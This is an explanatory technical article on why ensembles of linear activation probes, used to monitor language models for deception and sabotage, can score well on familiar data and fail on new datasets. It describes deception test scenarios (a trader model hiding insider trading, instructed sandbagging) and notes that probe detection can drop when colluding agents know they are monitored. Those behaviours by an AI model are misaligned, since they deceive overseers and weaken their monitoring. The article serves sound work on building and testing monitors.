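# Why ensembles of linear probes can gain accuracy on familiar data and fail on new datasets, and how to test for it

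## What are a linear probe, a probe ensemble and a held-out dataset?

A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates a property of a text, such as whether a statement is a lie, from the numbers that a language model computes while it processes that text. Researchers train the probe separately and leave the model unchanged. Since the model computes those numbers anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that probes need about a million times less computation than monitors that are themselves language models. That makes probes attractive as monitors for deception, sabotage and malicious prompts.

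A probe ensemble combines several probes into one score. It often performs better than a single probe on in-distribution tests, which use new examples from the same datasets as the training examples. When the ensemble is used as a monitor, it is applied to text from other sources, where its advantage can be smaller or absent, or it can perform worse than a single probe.

### Activations and the probe's score

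A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and its activations have 4,096 entries each, so a 200-token answer produces 6,400 activations. Anyone who builds a probe has to choose which of these activations to use.

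Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without disturbing it. In their test on the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last. In language models, the last layer is not always the best one to probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the best single layer for a truthfulness task was between 64% and 80% of the way through the model at all seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

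Given an activation h, the probe computes

score = w·h + b

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a vector h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. With h = (2, −1, 3), weights w = (0.5, 1, 0.2) and b = −0.1, the score is 1 − 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns this score, or logit, into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 0.5 becomes about 0.62.

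Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. It chooses the values that make the training labels most probable, normally with a penalty on large weights. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. When the training data come from several datasets, the largest would dominate w if every example counted equally. To prevent this, *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026), which probes for unsafe behaviour in AI agents, weights examples so that each class of each dataset has the same total weight.

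A simpler method sets w to the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative ones. Because this "mass-mean" probe needs no search, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare all 32 layers of a model before choosing one. The two methods can give w different directions because logistic regression can use any combination of entries that separates the training classes, including a weak but very consistent one, while the difference of means ignores how the entries vary together.

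A statement usually spans many tokens, but the probe has to give it one score. It can average the activations and score the average, or score each token and average the scores. For a linear probe, both methods give the same score, because the mean of w·h + b over the tokens equals w times the mean activation, plus b. Other ways of pooling can give a different score. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) includes a probe that scores each token, averages the scores within a moving window of 16 tokens and uses the highest average. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, so its score is not strictly linear in the activations.

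No rule for pooling across tokens works best on every dataset. A probe that used only the last token did poorly in all of McKenzie and colleagues' tests. The research group EleutherAI found that averaging over tokens did better than using the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another.

### AUROC and the detection rate

Most of the evidence on probes is reported as an AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose a probe for detecting lies gives three lies the scores 4, 2 and −1, and three honest statements the scores 1, −2 and −3. The lies at 4 and 2 each outscore all three honest statements, and the lie at −1 outscores two. The lie therefore scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair.

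A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A value reliably below 0.5 means the probe ranks the classes the wrong way round. In this report, one point means a difference of 0.01.

AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. The detection rate at a fixed false positive rate is the share of positives that score above a threshold chosen to flag a fixed share of the negatives, such as 1%. In the example, a threshold of 1.5 flags none of the honest statements and two of the three lies, so the detection rate is 67%.

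A probe can keep its AUROC on new data and lose its detection rate, for two separate reasons.

- The scores can shift. If every score in the example drops by 3 on a new dataset, the order of the examples stays the same and so does the AUROC of 0.89. The old threshold of 1.5 now catches no lies at all. A threshold chosen afresh on the new data would repair this, but it would require labelled examples from there.
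- A few negatives can score very high. Imagine that 2% of honest statements outscore every lie and the other 98% score below every lie. The AUROC is 0.98. Any threshold that flags only 1% of honest statements must sit above all the lies, so the detection rate is zero, and no new threshold helps.

Both problems occur in practice. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) describe a follow-up to their own work in which the colluding AI agents knew they were being monitored. The probes largely kept their ranking of the examples, but detection at a fixed threshold could fall sharply. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.95 for their chosen probe on development data, but at a 1% false positive rate their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations. The best language-model monitor in the same comparison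 caught 55%.

### Where the members of an ensemble come from

Each separately trained probe in an ensemble is called a member. Combining members helps only if they differ, and researchers make them differ in several ways.

- Different layers. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a study of probes for lies and sabotage, train one probe at each of six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. They average those whose training loss is low enough. Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, go below the level of layers and fit a detector to every attention head, one of the parallel units inside a layer. For a model with 40 layers of 32 heads that makes 1,280 detectors, plus 40 for the layers themselves.
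- Different resamples or random seeds. A bootstrap resample draws examples from the training set with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. *HalluTracer* (2026) trains a probe on each of several resamples and averages their logits. Seeds matter more for probes with a random starting point and no single best solution. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports the best of 100 seeds for each probe design, which is a selection from a pool of probes and not an ensemble.
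- Different training datasets. One member might learn from role-played lies and another from false financial reports. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for probes aimed at particular types of deception, and leaves combining them to future work.
- Different designs, for instance a logistic-regression probe beside a difference-of-means probe, or two probes with different pooling.

Training the probes in an ensemble on different datasets gives more variety than resampling one dataset or using different layers. Those two methods still expose every probe to the same topics, the same format and any quirks in how the dataset was built.

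### How an ensemble combines their scores

The simplest rule is to average the members' outputs, either as logits or as probabilities. Suppose three members give a statement logits of 5, −2 and −2. The mean logit is 0.33, which is above zero, so the ensemble classifies the statement as a lie. The corresponding probabilities are 0.99, 0.12 and 0.12. Their mean is 0.41, which is below 0.5, so the ensemble classifies the same statement as honest. Averaging logits lets one very confident member outweigh the others, while averaging probabilities limits its influence because each probability is between 0 and 1. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) cites earlier work that favours averaging probabilities because logits can differ in scale between models. The paper is about language models, not probes, but probes from different layers may well have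 the same problem.

Taking the maximum score suits specialised members, because only the probe for a given type of lie has to detect it. But it also increases false alarms. If ten members each flag 1% of honest statements and their errors are independent, the ensemble flags about 9.6% of honest statements.

Other rules use labelled data to set how much each member counts. A weighted average gives each member a fixed weight. Stacking trains a second classifier on the members' scores. Miyazato and colleagues rank their detectors on one half of a validation set and keep the best 30 from attention heads and the best 10 from layers. From these they add up to ten detectors, one at a time, as long as the score on the other half improves, and combine them with a logistic regression. Routing makes the weights depend on the input, so different members determine the result for different inputs. *Vertical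 Fusion* (2026), a study of image classifiers, compares most of these options across layers: averaging, majority voting, the best single layer, learned fixed weights, and routing to four experts or to one.

Once the member probes are trained, combining their scores with a plain average or a maximum needs no further labels. Weighted averages, stacking and routing need more labels to fit, and they transfer to new data only if the members' relative reliability does too.

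### One probe on several layers is not an ensemble

A probe that reads six layers is not necessarily an ensemble, because one can fit a single probe to the six activations joined end to end. In a model like Llama-3.1-8B, the joined vector has 24,576 entries.

If an ensemble averages the logits of six members, its score is a weighted sum of the same 24,576 numbers that the joint probe uses, but the two are fitted differently. Each member of the ensemble has to separate the classes using only its own layer. The joint probe can use the weights on one layer to correct for something in another, for example to subtract the topic of the text. It can therefore express more, but it also has more freedom to fit accidental patterns in the training set.

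When all the members read the same layer, the average of their logits is w̄·h + b̄, where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of the members' weights and constants. This average is itself a linear probe. Its w differs from the one a single fit would have found, but its boundary is still linear. Averaging probabilities or taking the maximum instead gives a nonlinear boundary.

Miyazato and colleagues compared averaging separately fitted detectors with fitting a single detector on the joined features. The detectors look for hallucinations, which are answers that get the facts or the image wrong, in models that answer questions about pictures. For the attention heads of Llama-3.2-11B on one dataset, the averaged ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.843 and the single detector 0.795. For whole layers, both scored 0.858. Training and test examples came from the same dataset, so the comparison is in-distribution.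 The paper does not explain why the ensemble does better in some cases.

The literature uses the names of these methods loosely, but a result for a design that processes layers jointly is not evidence about ensembles. Jiao and Anderson distinguish an "ensemble", which averages fitted probes, from a "multi-layer" readout, which selects the informative entries of each layer and combines them. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare their averaged ensemble with two joint designs, one of which is a small transformer.

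### What makes a dataset held-out

A held-out dataset is one from which no example was used to train the probe or to make any choice about it, including its layer, pooling, threshold and ensemble weights. This differs from the usual test split, whose examples are new to the probe but come from the same dataset as its training examples. Performance on a held-out dataset is called transfer. Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds out each dataset in a collection in turn.

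McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six outside datasets. Four of the six also had a development part, and the team used development data to choose its preferred probe design, so by the definition here only the other two are held-out for that probe.

Two datasets about "the same" property can differ in many respects, and each is a chance for a probe to go wrong.

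- Topic. One dataset may hold medical notes and another requests to an AI agent with software tools.
- Format and style. Texts vary in length, number of turns, tone and vocabulary. When McKenzie and colleagues first had a model write their training examples, particular words gave the stakes away, and they later filtered out examples in which words like "minor" or "trivial" settled the matter.
- How the text came about. The model under study may have written the answers itself (on-policy text), or the researchers may have taken them from another model or written them by hand (off-policy text). If all the lies are on-policy and all the honest answers off-policy, a probe can learn to tell the two sources apart and know nothing about lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues added off-policy examples to their on-policy sets to block this.
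- Class balance. A probe fitted where most examples are lies will tend to set b too high for data where lies are rare. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of positives, but accuracy does, and so does the share of alarms that are genuine.
- What the label means. "Deceptive" may mean that someone told the model to deceive, or that it did deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that its probes tracked the instruction and not whether the deception had come off. Hollinsworth and colleagues label only statements that the model believes to be false, which leaves out misleading truths.

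A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training datasets but not in general. Any item on this list can produce a shortcut, except perhaps the last. In that case, the new dataset is labeled for a different question, so even a probe that uses no shortcuts may give the wrong answer.

### The running example

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) uses deception datasets from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that together show most of these differences. In the role-play dataset, the model is in a simple invented scenario where it has an opportunity to lie. In the insider-trading dataset, it acts as a trader who has used inside information. In one part, it is asked to report on the trade. In the other, it has already hidden its use of inside information and is asked to confirm that it used none. In the third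 dataset, which covers sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the model is instructed to do badly on some tasks and behave normally on others.

Yoo and Skapars train a probe on role-play and test it on the rest. Its input is the layer 15 activations of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the model's response. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive.

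| Dataset | Honest | Deceptive | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 59 | 172 | 74% |
| Insider trading, report | 194 | 61 | 24% |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 38 | 84 | 69% |
| Sandbagging | 375 | 246 | 40% |

The table and the experiments both leave out the ambiguous responses, which make up between 19% and 46% of each dataset, so the scores cover only the clearer cases. The datasets are also small. A probe trained on role-play has only 59 honest responses from which to learn what honesty looks like in a trader's report.

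The meaning of the label also changes from one dataset to the next. The trader chooses whether to admit in its report what it did. The sandbagging model follows an instruction to do badly, and its deception may be only a wrong answer to a question it could have answered correctly.

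## Why can averaging probes raise the score on familiar data and not on new data?

Averaging several probes cancels errors that differ between them but not errors they share. On text like the training data, much of each probe's error isn't shared by the others, so the average ranks examples better than a typical single probe does. On a new dataset, the probes may all err in the same way because they were trained on similar examples and use activations from the same model. Averaging then cancels little error and can even make the ranking worse.

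### Members with correlated noise

A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose every member of an ensemble gives an example the score

score = yμ + noise

where y is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest statement. The signal μ is half the distance between the average lie and the average honest statement. The noise covers everything else that moves the score, such as the topic or the choice of words. It follows a normal distribution with variance σ², and the noise in any two members has correlation ρ. This correlation applies within a class. Two accurate probes also agree because both follow the label, and ρ leaves that agreement out.

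The average of M members still has the signal μ. To find its noise, add up the M variances and the M(M − 1) covariances and divide by M²:

noise variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

The part with M in it shrinks as the ensemble grows. The part ρσ² stays however many members join.

The difference between the scores of a random lie and a random honest statement has mean 2μ and twice the noise variance of one score. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

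AUROC = Φ(√2 × signal / noise)

Here "noise" means the standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

With μ = 0.8 and σ = 1, a single probe has an AUROC of 0.871. Averaging six such probes with ρ = 0.4 reduces the noise variance to 0.5 and raises the AUROC to 0.945, a gain of 7.4 points. If ρ is 0.9, the AUROC rises only to 0.881. Adding more probes would not help much in either case, since an infinitely large ensemble would reach 0.963 with ρ = 0.4 and 0.883 with ρ = 0.9.

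We can apply the six probes with ρ = 0.4 to a new dataset where the noise is the same but every probe's signal has changed.

| Signal on the new data | One member | Ensemble of six | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (unchanged) | 0.871 | 0.945 | +7.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.802 | 0.885 | +8.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.714 | 0.788 | +7.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.611 | 0.655 | +4.4 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.389 | 0.345 | −4.4 |

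The lift from averaging is slightly larger at a signal of 0.6 than at 0.8, because an AUROC near 1 has little room to rise. Even at half the original signal, the ensemble keeps its full advantage over one member, although both score much worse. A low score on new data therefore doesn't prove that averaging has stopped working.

The effect reverses when the signal is below zero. A signal of −0.2 means the probe tends to score honest statements above lies. Averaging removes the noise that hid this tendency, so the ensemble wrongly ranks lies below honest statements more consistently than one member does. Such inversions occur with real probes.

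The lift can also almost disappear without an inversion, if ρ rises. If the signal on a new dataset is still 0.4 but an unfamiliar format disturbs all six probes alike and raises ρ to 0.9, one member scores 0.714 and the ensemble 0.723. The lift shrinks from 7.4 points to less than one, although each member does as well by itself as before.

### What a shared shortcut does

A signal can change sign when part of it comes from a shortcut. Suppose each member has a signal of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from something that correlates with lying in general and 0.5 comes from the length of the answer, because the lies in the training data happen to be long. If length always matches the label in data from that source, no test on that data can separate the two parts.

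On a new dataset, the shortcut may still work, be absent, vary at random, or point to the wrong label. The table gives the AUROC in each case for one member, for six members that all use length, and for six members that each use a different shortcut. The remaining noise is as before, with ρ = 0.4.

| The shortcut on the new data | One member | Six members, one shared shortcut | Six members, six different shortcuts |
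|---|---|---|---|
| Still matches the label | 0.871 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Is absent | 0.664 | 0.726 | 0.726 |
| Varies at random | 0.647 | 0.685 | 0.718 |
| Points the other way | 0.389 | 0.345 | 0.345 |

Probes that share one shortcut and probes that use different shortcuts form ensembles that look identical on the training source. The ensembles differ only on data where the shortcuts vary at random. If all six probes rely on length, they will all get a long honest answer wrong, and averaging cannot help. If they rely on six different features, only some of them will get a given answer wrong, and averaging cancels most of the error. Using different features does not help when all six shortcuts reverse together, so that each points to the wrong label.

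Probes seem to learn shortcuts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that Levinstein and Herrmann's truth probes failed on changes as simple as negating a sentence. Marks and Tegmark suggested that such probes may pick up features that merely correlate with truth in their training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found a similar weakness in probes that grade language learners' proficiency. On a measure of agreement with the true grades, the probes scored 0.141 above a baseline for texts from familiar collections and 0.043 above it for texts from unfamiliar ones. The paper attributes the drop to the probes relying on cues such as the writer's language and topic.

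### When some members transfer and others do not

A new dataset can affect the probes in an ensemble differently. Suppose that three of the six probes have a signal of 0.5 on the new data and the other three have a signal of −0.3. The first three each have an AUROC of 0.760 and the other three 0.336, for an average of 0.548. The ensemble's signal is the mean of the six signals, 0.1, and its AUROC is 0.579.

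The ensemble scores 3.1 points higher than the average member but 18.1 points lower than one of the good members. Someone without labels from the new dataset cannot tell which members are good there, so the average member's score is a fair estimate of what picking one at random would give. Someone with a reason to trust a particular member should compare the ensemble with that one.

The same thing happens on real data when language models vote on exam questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, and the best single model 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a vote cannot correct an error that most of the voters make. The comparison somewhat overstates the single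 model's advantage, because that model was picked as the best using the same benchmark.

### Bias, variance and covariance

Statisticians describe the same limit in more general terms. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, derived an expression for the error of an average of several estimators from their bias, variance and covariance and the noise in the data. The entry *Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition* in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining gives it in its standard form, without the noise in the data:

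expected squared error = bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

Retraining a probe on another resample would give a somewhat different score on the same example. For that example, the bias is the gap between the true label and the average score over all the probes that training might have produced. The variance measures how much the score changes from one retraining to the next, and the covariance measures how much the scores of an ensemble's members change together. Averaging M probes divides the variance term by M but doesn't change the bias.

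Suppose the correct score for a lie is 1, and on familiar data retrained probes give it 0.7 on average, with a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of 0.01 between probes. The expected squared error of one probe is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Averaging five probes reduces it by 18%, to 0.09 + 0.008 + 0.008 = 0.106.

Suppose that on a new dataset the probes give a lie an average score of 0.2, with a variance of 0.08 and a covariance of 0.02. One probe then has an expected error of 0.72, and the ensemble has an expected error of 0.672. Averaging removes twice as much error as it did on the familiar example, but only 7% of the total, and the ensemble still classifies the lie as honest because its average score is near 0.2.

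Averaging cannot remove the error when an odd phrase misleads every probe. This error counts as shared noise in the model with signal and noise, where the probes are fixed and the examples vary, but as bias in the decomposition, where the example is fixed and the training varies.

Averaging affects only the variance and covariance terms, so most advice on building ensembles concerns those. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* recommends making the members as weakly correlated as possible, and notes that the covariance vanishes when each member has an independent training set. It adds that the bias depends only on the properties of the individual estimators. Six independent samples from the role-play dataset would therefore produce less correlated probes, but all six would still learn what role-play looks like.

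*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows how large the shared part of the error can be. When language models estimated quantities such as populations, the correlation between the errors of repeated estimates was between 0.70 and 0.95. At those values, averaging any number of estimates leaves 70% to 95% of the variance, and all of any bias the model has on a given question. The estimates came from complete language models, so the figures may not apply to probes.

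### A guarantee that does not cover AUROC

For some measures of error, including the squared error of a predicted probability (the Brier score), an average of the members' probabilities always scores at least as well as the members do on average. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the gap in Brier score equals the variance among the members' predictions. This result holds for each example separately, so it still holds when the data shifts.

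The guarantee compares the ensemble with the average member, so a particular member may still be better. It also doesn't extend to AUROC or accuracy. For example, averaging the probabilities of the probes with a signal of −0.2 makes their wrong predictions less extreme, which improves the Brier score, but it also makes their wrong ranking more consistent, which lowers the AUROC. So even if an ensemble improves the squared error on every new dataset, it may not catch more lies.

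Some arguments for ensembles under shift depend on the members being unbiased on the shifted data. *DeepBooTS* (2025), a paper on time-series forecasting, makes this assumption when it concludes that an ensemble's total error on shifted data stays below that of any single model. The paper also notes that a bias common to all the members would remain in the ensemble, which is what to expect when probes rely on a shortcut.

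### Which shifts averaging can repair

Datasets can differ in what their examples look like or in how the labels relate to them. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) connects each kind of difference to a term of the decomposition.

In a diversity shift, new kinds of input appear but the relation between input and label stays the same. The further the new inputs are from the training inputs, the less training constrains the model's predictions on them. Separately trained models then disagree more, so the variance grows, and averaging can reduce it. Ramé and colleagues prove this link between distance and variance under simplifying assumptions, including that the network is very wide.

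In a correlation shift, the same input would get a different label, as happens when a shortcut reverses. The models have all learned the old relation correctly, so the error they share grows, which increases the bias. Inputs of a kind that never appeared in training can also increase the bias.

The experiments fit this account. DomainBed is a collection of image datasets in which the test images have a style or location that was absent from training, so diversity shift dominates. Averaging the predictions of 20 models raised the mean accuracy over five of these datasets from 64.6% to 67.1%. ColoredMNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label, and the strength of that correlation differs between its three parts. On average over the parts, an ensemble of 20 models reached 51.3% accuracy and single models 51.7%. On the part where the correlation is reversed,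 the ensemble reached 9.9% and single models 10.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

Ramé and colleagues mainly study averaging networks' weights, and use averaging predictions for comparison. Averaging weights only approximates averaging predictions in a neural network, but for linear probes on the same layer it gives the same result as averaging logits.

Most changes between deception datasets probably combine a new topic with a new meaning of "deceptive". Averaging may help with a new topic, such as when a probe trained on medical notes is tested on financial reports. Between Yoo and Skapars' insider-trading and sandbagging datasets, the meaning of "deceptive" changes too, and adding more probes trained on insider trading cannot supply the meaning used in the sandbagging dataset.

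### Weights learned on the training source

So far, every probe has had equal weight. If a weighted average or a stacked classifier learns its weights on the training source, probes that use a shortcut will get more weight than their accuracy on other datasets justifies.

Suppose an ensemble has two members, each with independent noise of variance 1. Member A uses a shortcut and has a signal of 1.5 on the training source, while member B doesn't use it and has a signal of 0.5. Because the noise is equal and independent, the best weights are proportional to the signals, so A gets three times the weight of B. On a new dataset, B's signal stays at 0.5 but A's drops to −0.3.

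| | Training source | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.983 | 0.336 |
| Member B | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Plain average | 0.977 | 0.579 |
| Learned weights | 0.987 | 0.429 |

The learned weights gain one point over the plain average on the training source and lose 15 points on the new dataset. They are the best possible weights for the data they were fitted to, but nothing in that data showed that A would fail on the new dataset.

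When members are correlated, stacking can give a useful probe a negative weight. Suppose two probes have signals of 0.8 and 0.5 and a noise correlation of 0.8. The best weights are in the ratio 0.4 to −0.14, so the classifier subtracts the weaker probe to cancel the noise they share. On the training source, this gives an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.834 for a plain average. If the stronger probe's signal falls to 0.3 on new data and nothing else changes, the plain average falls to 0.725, but the stacked score falls to 0.593 because the classifier still subtracts the other probe, which is now the better one.

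### A member whose scores grow on new data

Multiplying all of one probe's scores by ten leaves its AUROC unchanged but gives that probe far more influence in an ensemble that averages logits.

One probe can dominate the average without anyone intending it. If a new kind of text produces unusually large activations in the directions that one probe reads, that probe's logits will grow too. Suppose that five of six members have a signal of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1 on the new data, while the sixth has a signal of −0.3. With ρ = 0.4, the average has an AUROC of 0.768 because the five good members outweigh the bad one. If the sixth member's scores are ten times as large, the AUROC of the average falls to 0.477, even though each member's own AUROC stays the same.

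Image classifiers have a version of this problem. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) examines a method that averages OpenAI's image model CLIP with a copy fine-tuned on the image collection ImageNet. On a set of difficult images, the fine-tuned copy was right 37% of the time, but its average confidence was above 70%. Its overconfident mistakes dominated the average. Training the copy to be less overconfident raised the combined model's mean accuracy on five shifted test sets from 63.0% to 64.9%. Dividing the copy's weights by a constant raised it nearly as much.

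Rescaling each probe on the training source corrects only the differences in scale that already exist there. Lin and colleagues found that a correction fitted on ImageNet did not make the fine-tuned model's confidence accurate on the shifted datasets, where the model was more overconfident. Averaging probabilities instead of logits helps only partly, because a probe that gives nearly every new text a probability close to 0 or 1 can still have more influence than the other probes.

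### Choosing among many candidates

Researchers usually choose an ensemble's layers, pooling and members before testing it. Every choice based on scores from the training source can widen the gap between the ensemble's scores on familiar and new data, for two reasons.

One reason is that a probe can be selected because it scored well by luck. Suppose that 50 candidate probes all have a true AUROC of 0.87, and that each is scored on a small validation set with an independent error of standard deviation 0.02. The highest score will be about 0.915 on average. Fresh examples from the same source are enough to reveal this overestimate. Miyazato and colleagues partly guard against it by splitting their validation set in two.

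The other reason is that shortcuts score well on the training source. If probes that rely on answer length score 0.95 there and the others score 0.85, any sensible selection method will keep the length-based probes, and the resulting ensemble will tend to contain similar probes. Validating on more examples or on a second half of the data does not help if the examples come from the same source.

The ColoredMNIST results reported by Ramé and colleagues show the size of this effect. They chose models either by accuracy on held-back images from the training parts or by accuracy on the part with the reversed colours. With ordinary training, accuracy on the reversed part was 10.3% using the first method and 21.5% using the second. With IRM, a method that tries to learn only relations that hold in every training part, it was 10.2% and 58.5%. The candidates evidently included models that did better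 on the reversed part, but choosing by accuracy on the training parts did not select them. The higher figures are not fair estimates of transfer, because the choice used labels from the test part.

The average of all 20 models stayed at 9.9% either way because it involved no selection. Leaving selection out of an ensemble removes one source of optimistic bias, but not a shortcut that most of the candidates share.

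### When members rely on different shortcuts

There is a serious argument that ensembles should instead do especially well on new data, because separately trained models may pick up different shortcuts.

Lin and colleagues illustrate how averaging can correct errors with a classifier for camels, cows and dogs. In the training data, background and fur are both correlated with the animal. One model learns shape and background, and the other learns shape and fur. Both are then shown a dog with camel-brown fur standing on grass, the usual background for cows. The first model gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, so it predicts "cow". The second gives them 0.4, 0 and 0.6, so it predicts "camel". The average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the ensemble correctly predicts "dog" although both members were wrong. Lin and colleagues found many such cases when they averaged the original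 CLIP with its fine-tuned copy.

The theory generalises the example. Each of two models learns two reliable features and three shortcuts, with no overlap between the models. On new data, each shortcut may break and then indicate a class at random. A single model's two reliable features are clearly outvoted only if all three of its shortcuts indicate the same wrong class. The average has four reliable features, so at least five of its six shortcuts must do so, which is much less likely. In a simulation in which shortcuts broke with a probability of 90%, single models were right 87% of the time and the ensemble 97%. When the two models shared one reliable feature and one shortcut, the ensemble's accuracy was 94%.

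Lin and colleagues tested both situations in real networks by placing 32 coloured patches around each handwritten digit. During training, the colour of every patch matched the digit. At test time, each patch had an 80% chance of a random colour. In one version the patches varied separately, so there were 32 shortcuts, while in the other they all had the same colour, so there was only one.

| Number of models averaged | 32 separate shortcuts | One shortcut |
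|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 63.5% | 27.7% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 27.8% |

The result is compatible with the claim that averaging leaves bias unchanged. In the decomposition, bias is only the error that all training runs share. A shortcut that some runs pick up and others do not makes the runs differ from one another, so it counts as variance, which averaging reduces.

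How far this carries over to lie detection is uncertain, and there are several grounds for expecting less.

- A lie detector has only two classes. In the example with the animals, the wrong votes went to different wrong answers. With two classes there is only one wrong answer. If two probes both give a lie a logit below zero, their average is below zero too, so an ensemble that averages logits with a threshold of zero cannot correct a mistake that all its members make. It can still gain from members that err on different examples.
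- The theory and the experiment randomise the shortcuts. They do not reverse them. A reversal that affects every member leaves nothing to cancel, as the bottom row of the table on answer length shows.
- The shortcuts break independently of each other. A new deception dataset may change length, tone and format all at once.
- The networks differed because they started from different random weights. A new seed does not change a logistic-regression probe with a penalty on large weights, so variety has to come from elsewhere.
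- The second model must be reasonably good. In one of the paper's calculations, adding a model that had learned no reliable features made the average worse than the better model alone.

The theory's accuracy is also an average over all the ways the shortcuts might break, so an ensemble can have a better average and still do worse on the particular dataset a monitor is used on.

### Do ensembles gain more than their familiar score predicts?

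Even when an ensemble does better on new data, it may simply be a more accurate classifier overall. For many image models, plotting accuracy on a shifted test set against accuracy on the familiar one gives points near a line. An ensemble with special resistance to shift would lie above that line, not just further along it.

Abe and colleagues tested this with 137 single networks for the image collection CIFAR10 and 78 for ImageNet. They built ensembles by averaging the outputs of four copies of a network that differed only in their random start and the order of the training examples. The shifted tests used newly collected versions of the same datasets, images from another source and artificially corrupted images. The ensembles fell on the same line relating performance on familiar data to performance on shifted data as the single models, and the coefficients of the two fitted lines differed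 by at most 1%. Ensembles that mixed network designs did no better relative to this line.

The ensembles beat their members on shifted data, but did no better than a single network with the same accuracy on familiar data. On CIFAR10, an ensemble of four small networks performed almost identically to one larger network, and both improved on a single small network largely on the same images. The paper warns that it is dangerous to assume that ensembles fix the weaknesses of single models when the data may shift.

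The model with signal and noise produces a line of this kind for probes. If a new dataset multiplies every member's signal by the same factor and leaves the noise alone, then

Φ⁻¹(new AUROC) = factor × Φ⁻¹(old AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ. The formula holds for one probe and for an average alike. With a factor of 0.5, an ensemble that scores 0.945 at home will score 0.788 on the new data, and so will any single probe that scores 0.945 at home. If the factor is negative, the line slopes downward, and whichever classifier was better on familiar data is worse on the new. To leave the line, an ensemble must combine members whose signals respond differently to the shift, or whose noise becomes more or less correlated.

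The average of CLIP and its fine-tuned copy appears to be such a case. Lin and colleagues report that the average reached 81.7% on ImageNet and the fine-tuned copy 81.3%. On the five shifted sets, mean accuracy was 63.0% for the average, 58.1% for the original CLIP and 53.8% for the fine-tuned copy. The average therefore beat the fine-tuned copy by 0.4 percentage points on familiar images and by 9.2 on unfamiliar ones.

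A plausible explanation for the difference from Abe and colleagues' result is the members' training data. Their networks were all trained on the same images. The original CLIP was trained on other data before a copy was fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the two members were less likely to share ImageNet's shortcuts. If this conjecture is right, probes trained on different datasets would make better ensemble members than probes that differ only in their layer or resample.

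These experiments all test neural networks that learn their own features, mostly for recognising images, rather than linear probes. The probes in an ensemble all take activations from the same fixed language model as input, so they may be more alike than separately trained networks. Abe and colleagues limit their conclusions to neural networks and suspect that the results depend on the very large number of parameters in such models. A comparable test for probes would score the ensemble and a single probe with the same in-distribution AUROC on the held-out dataset. The single probe could, for instance, be one trained on more examples.

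## How far do scores from one dataset overstate what a probe does on another?

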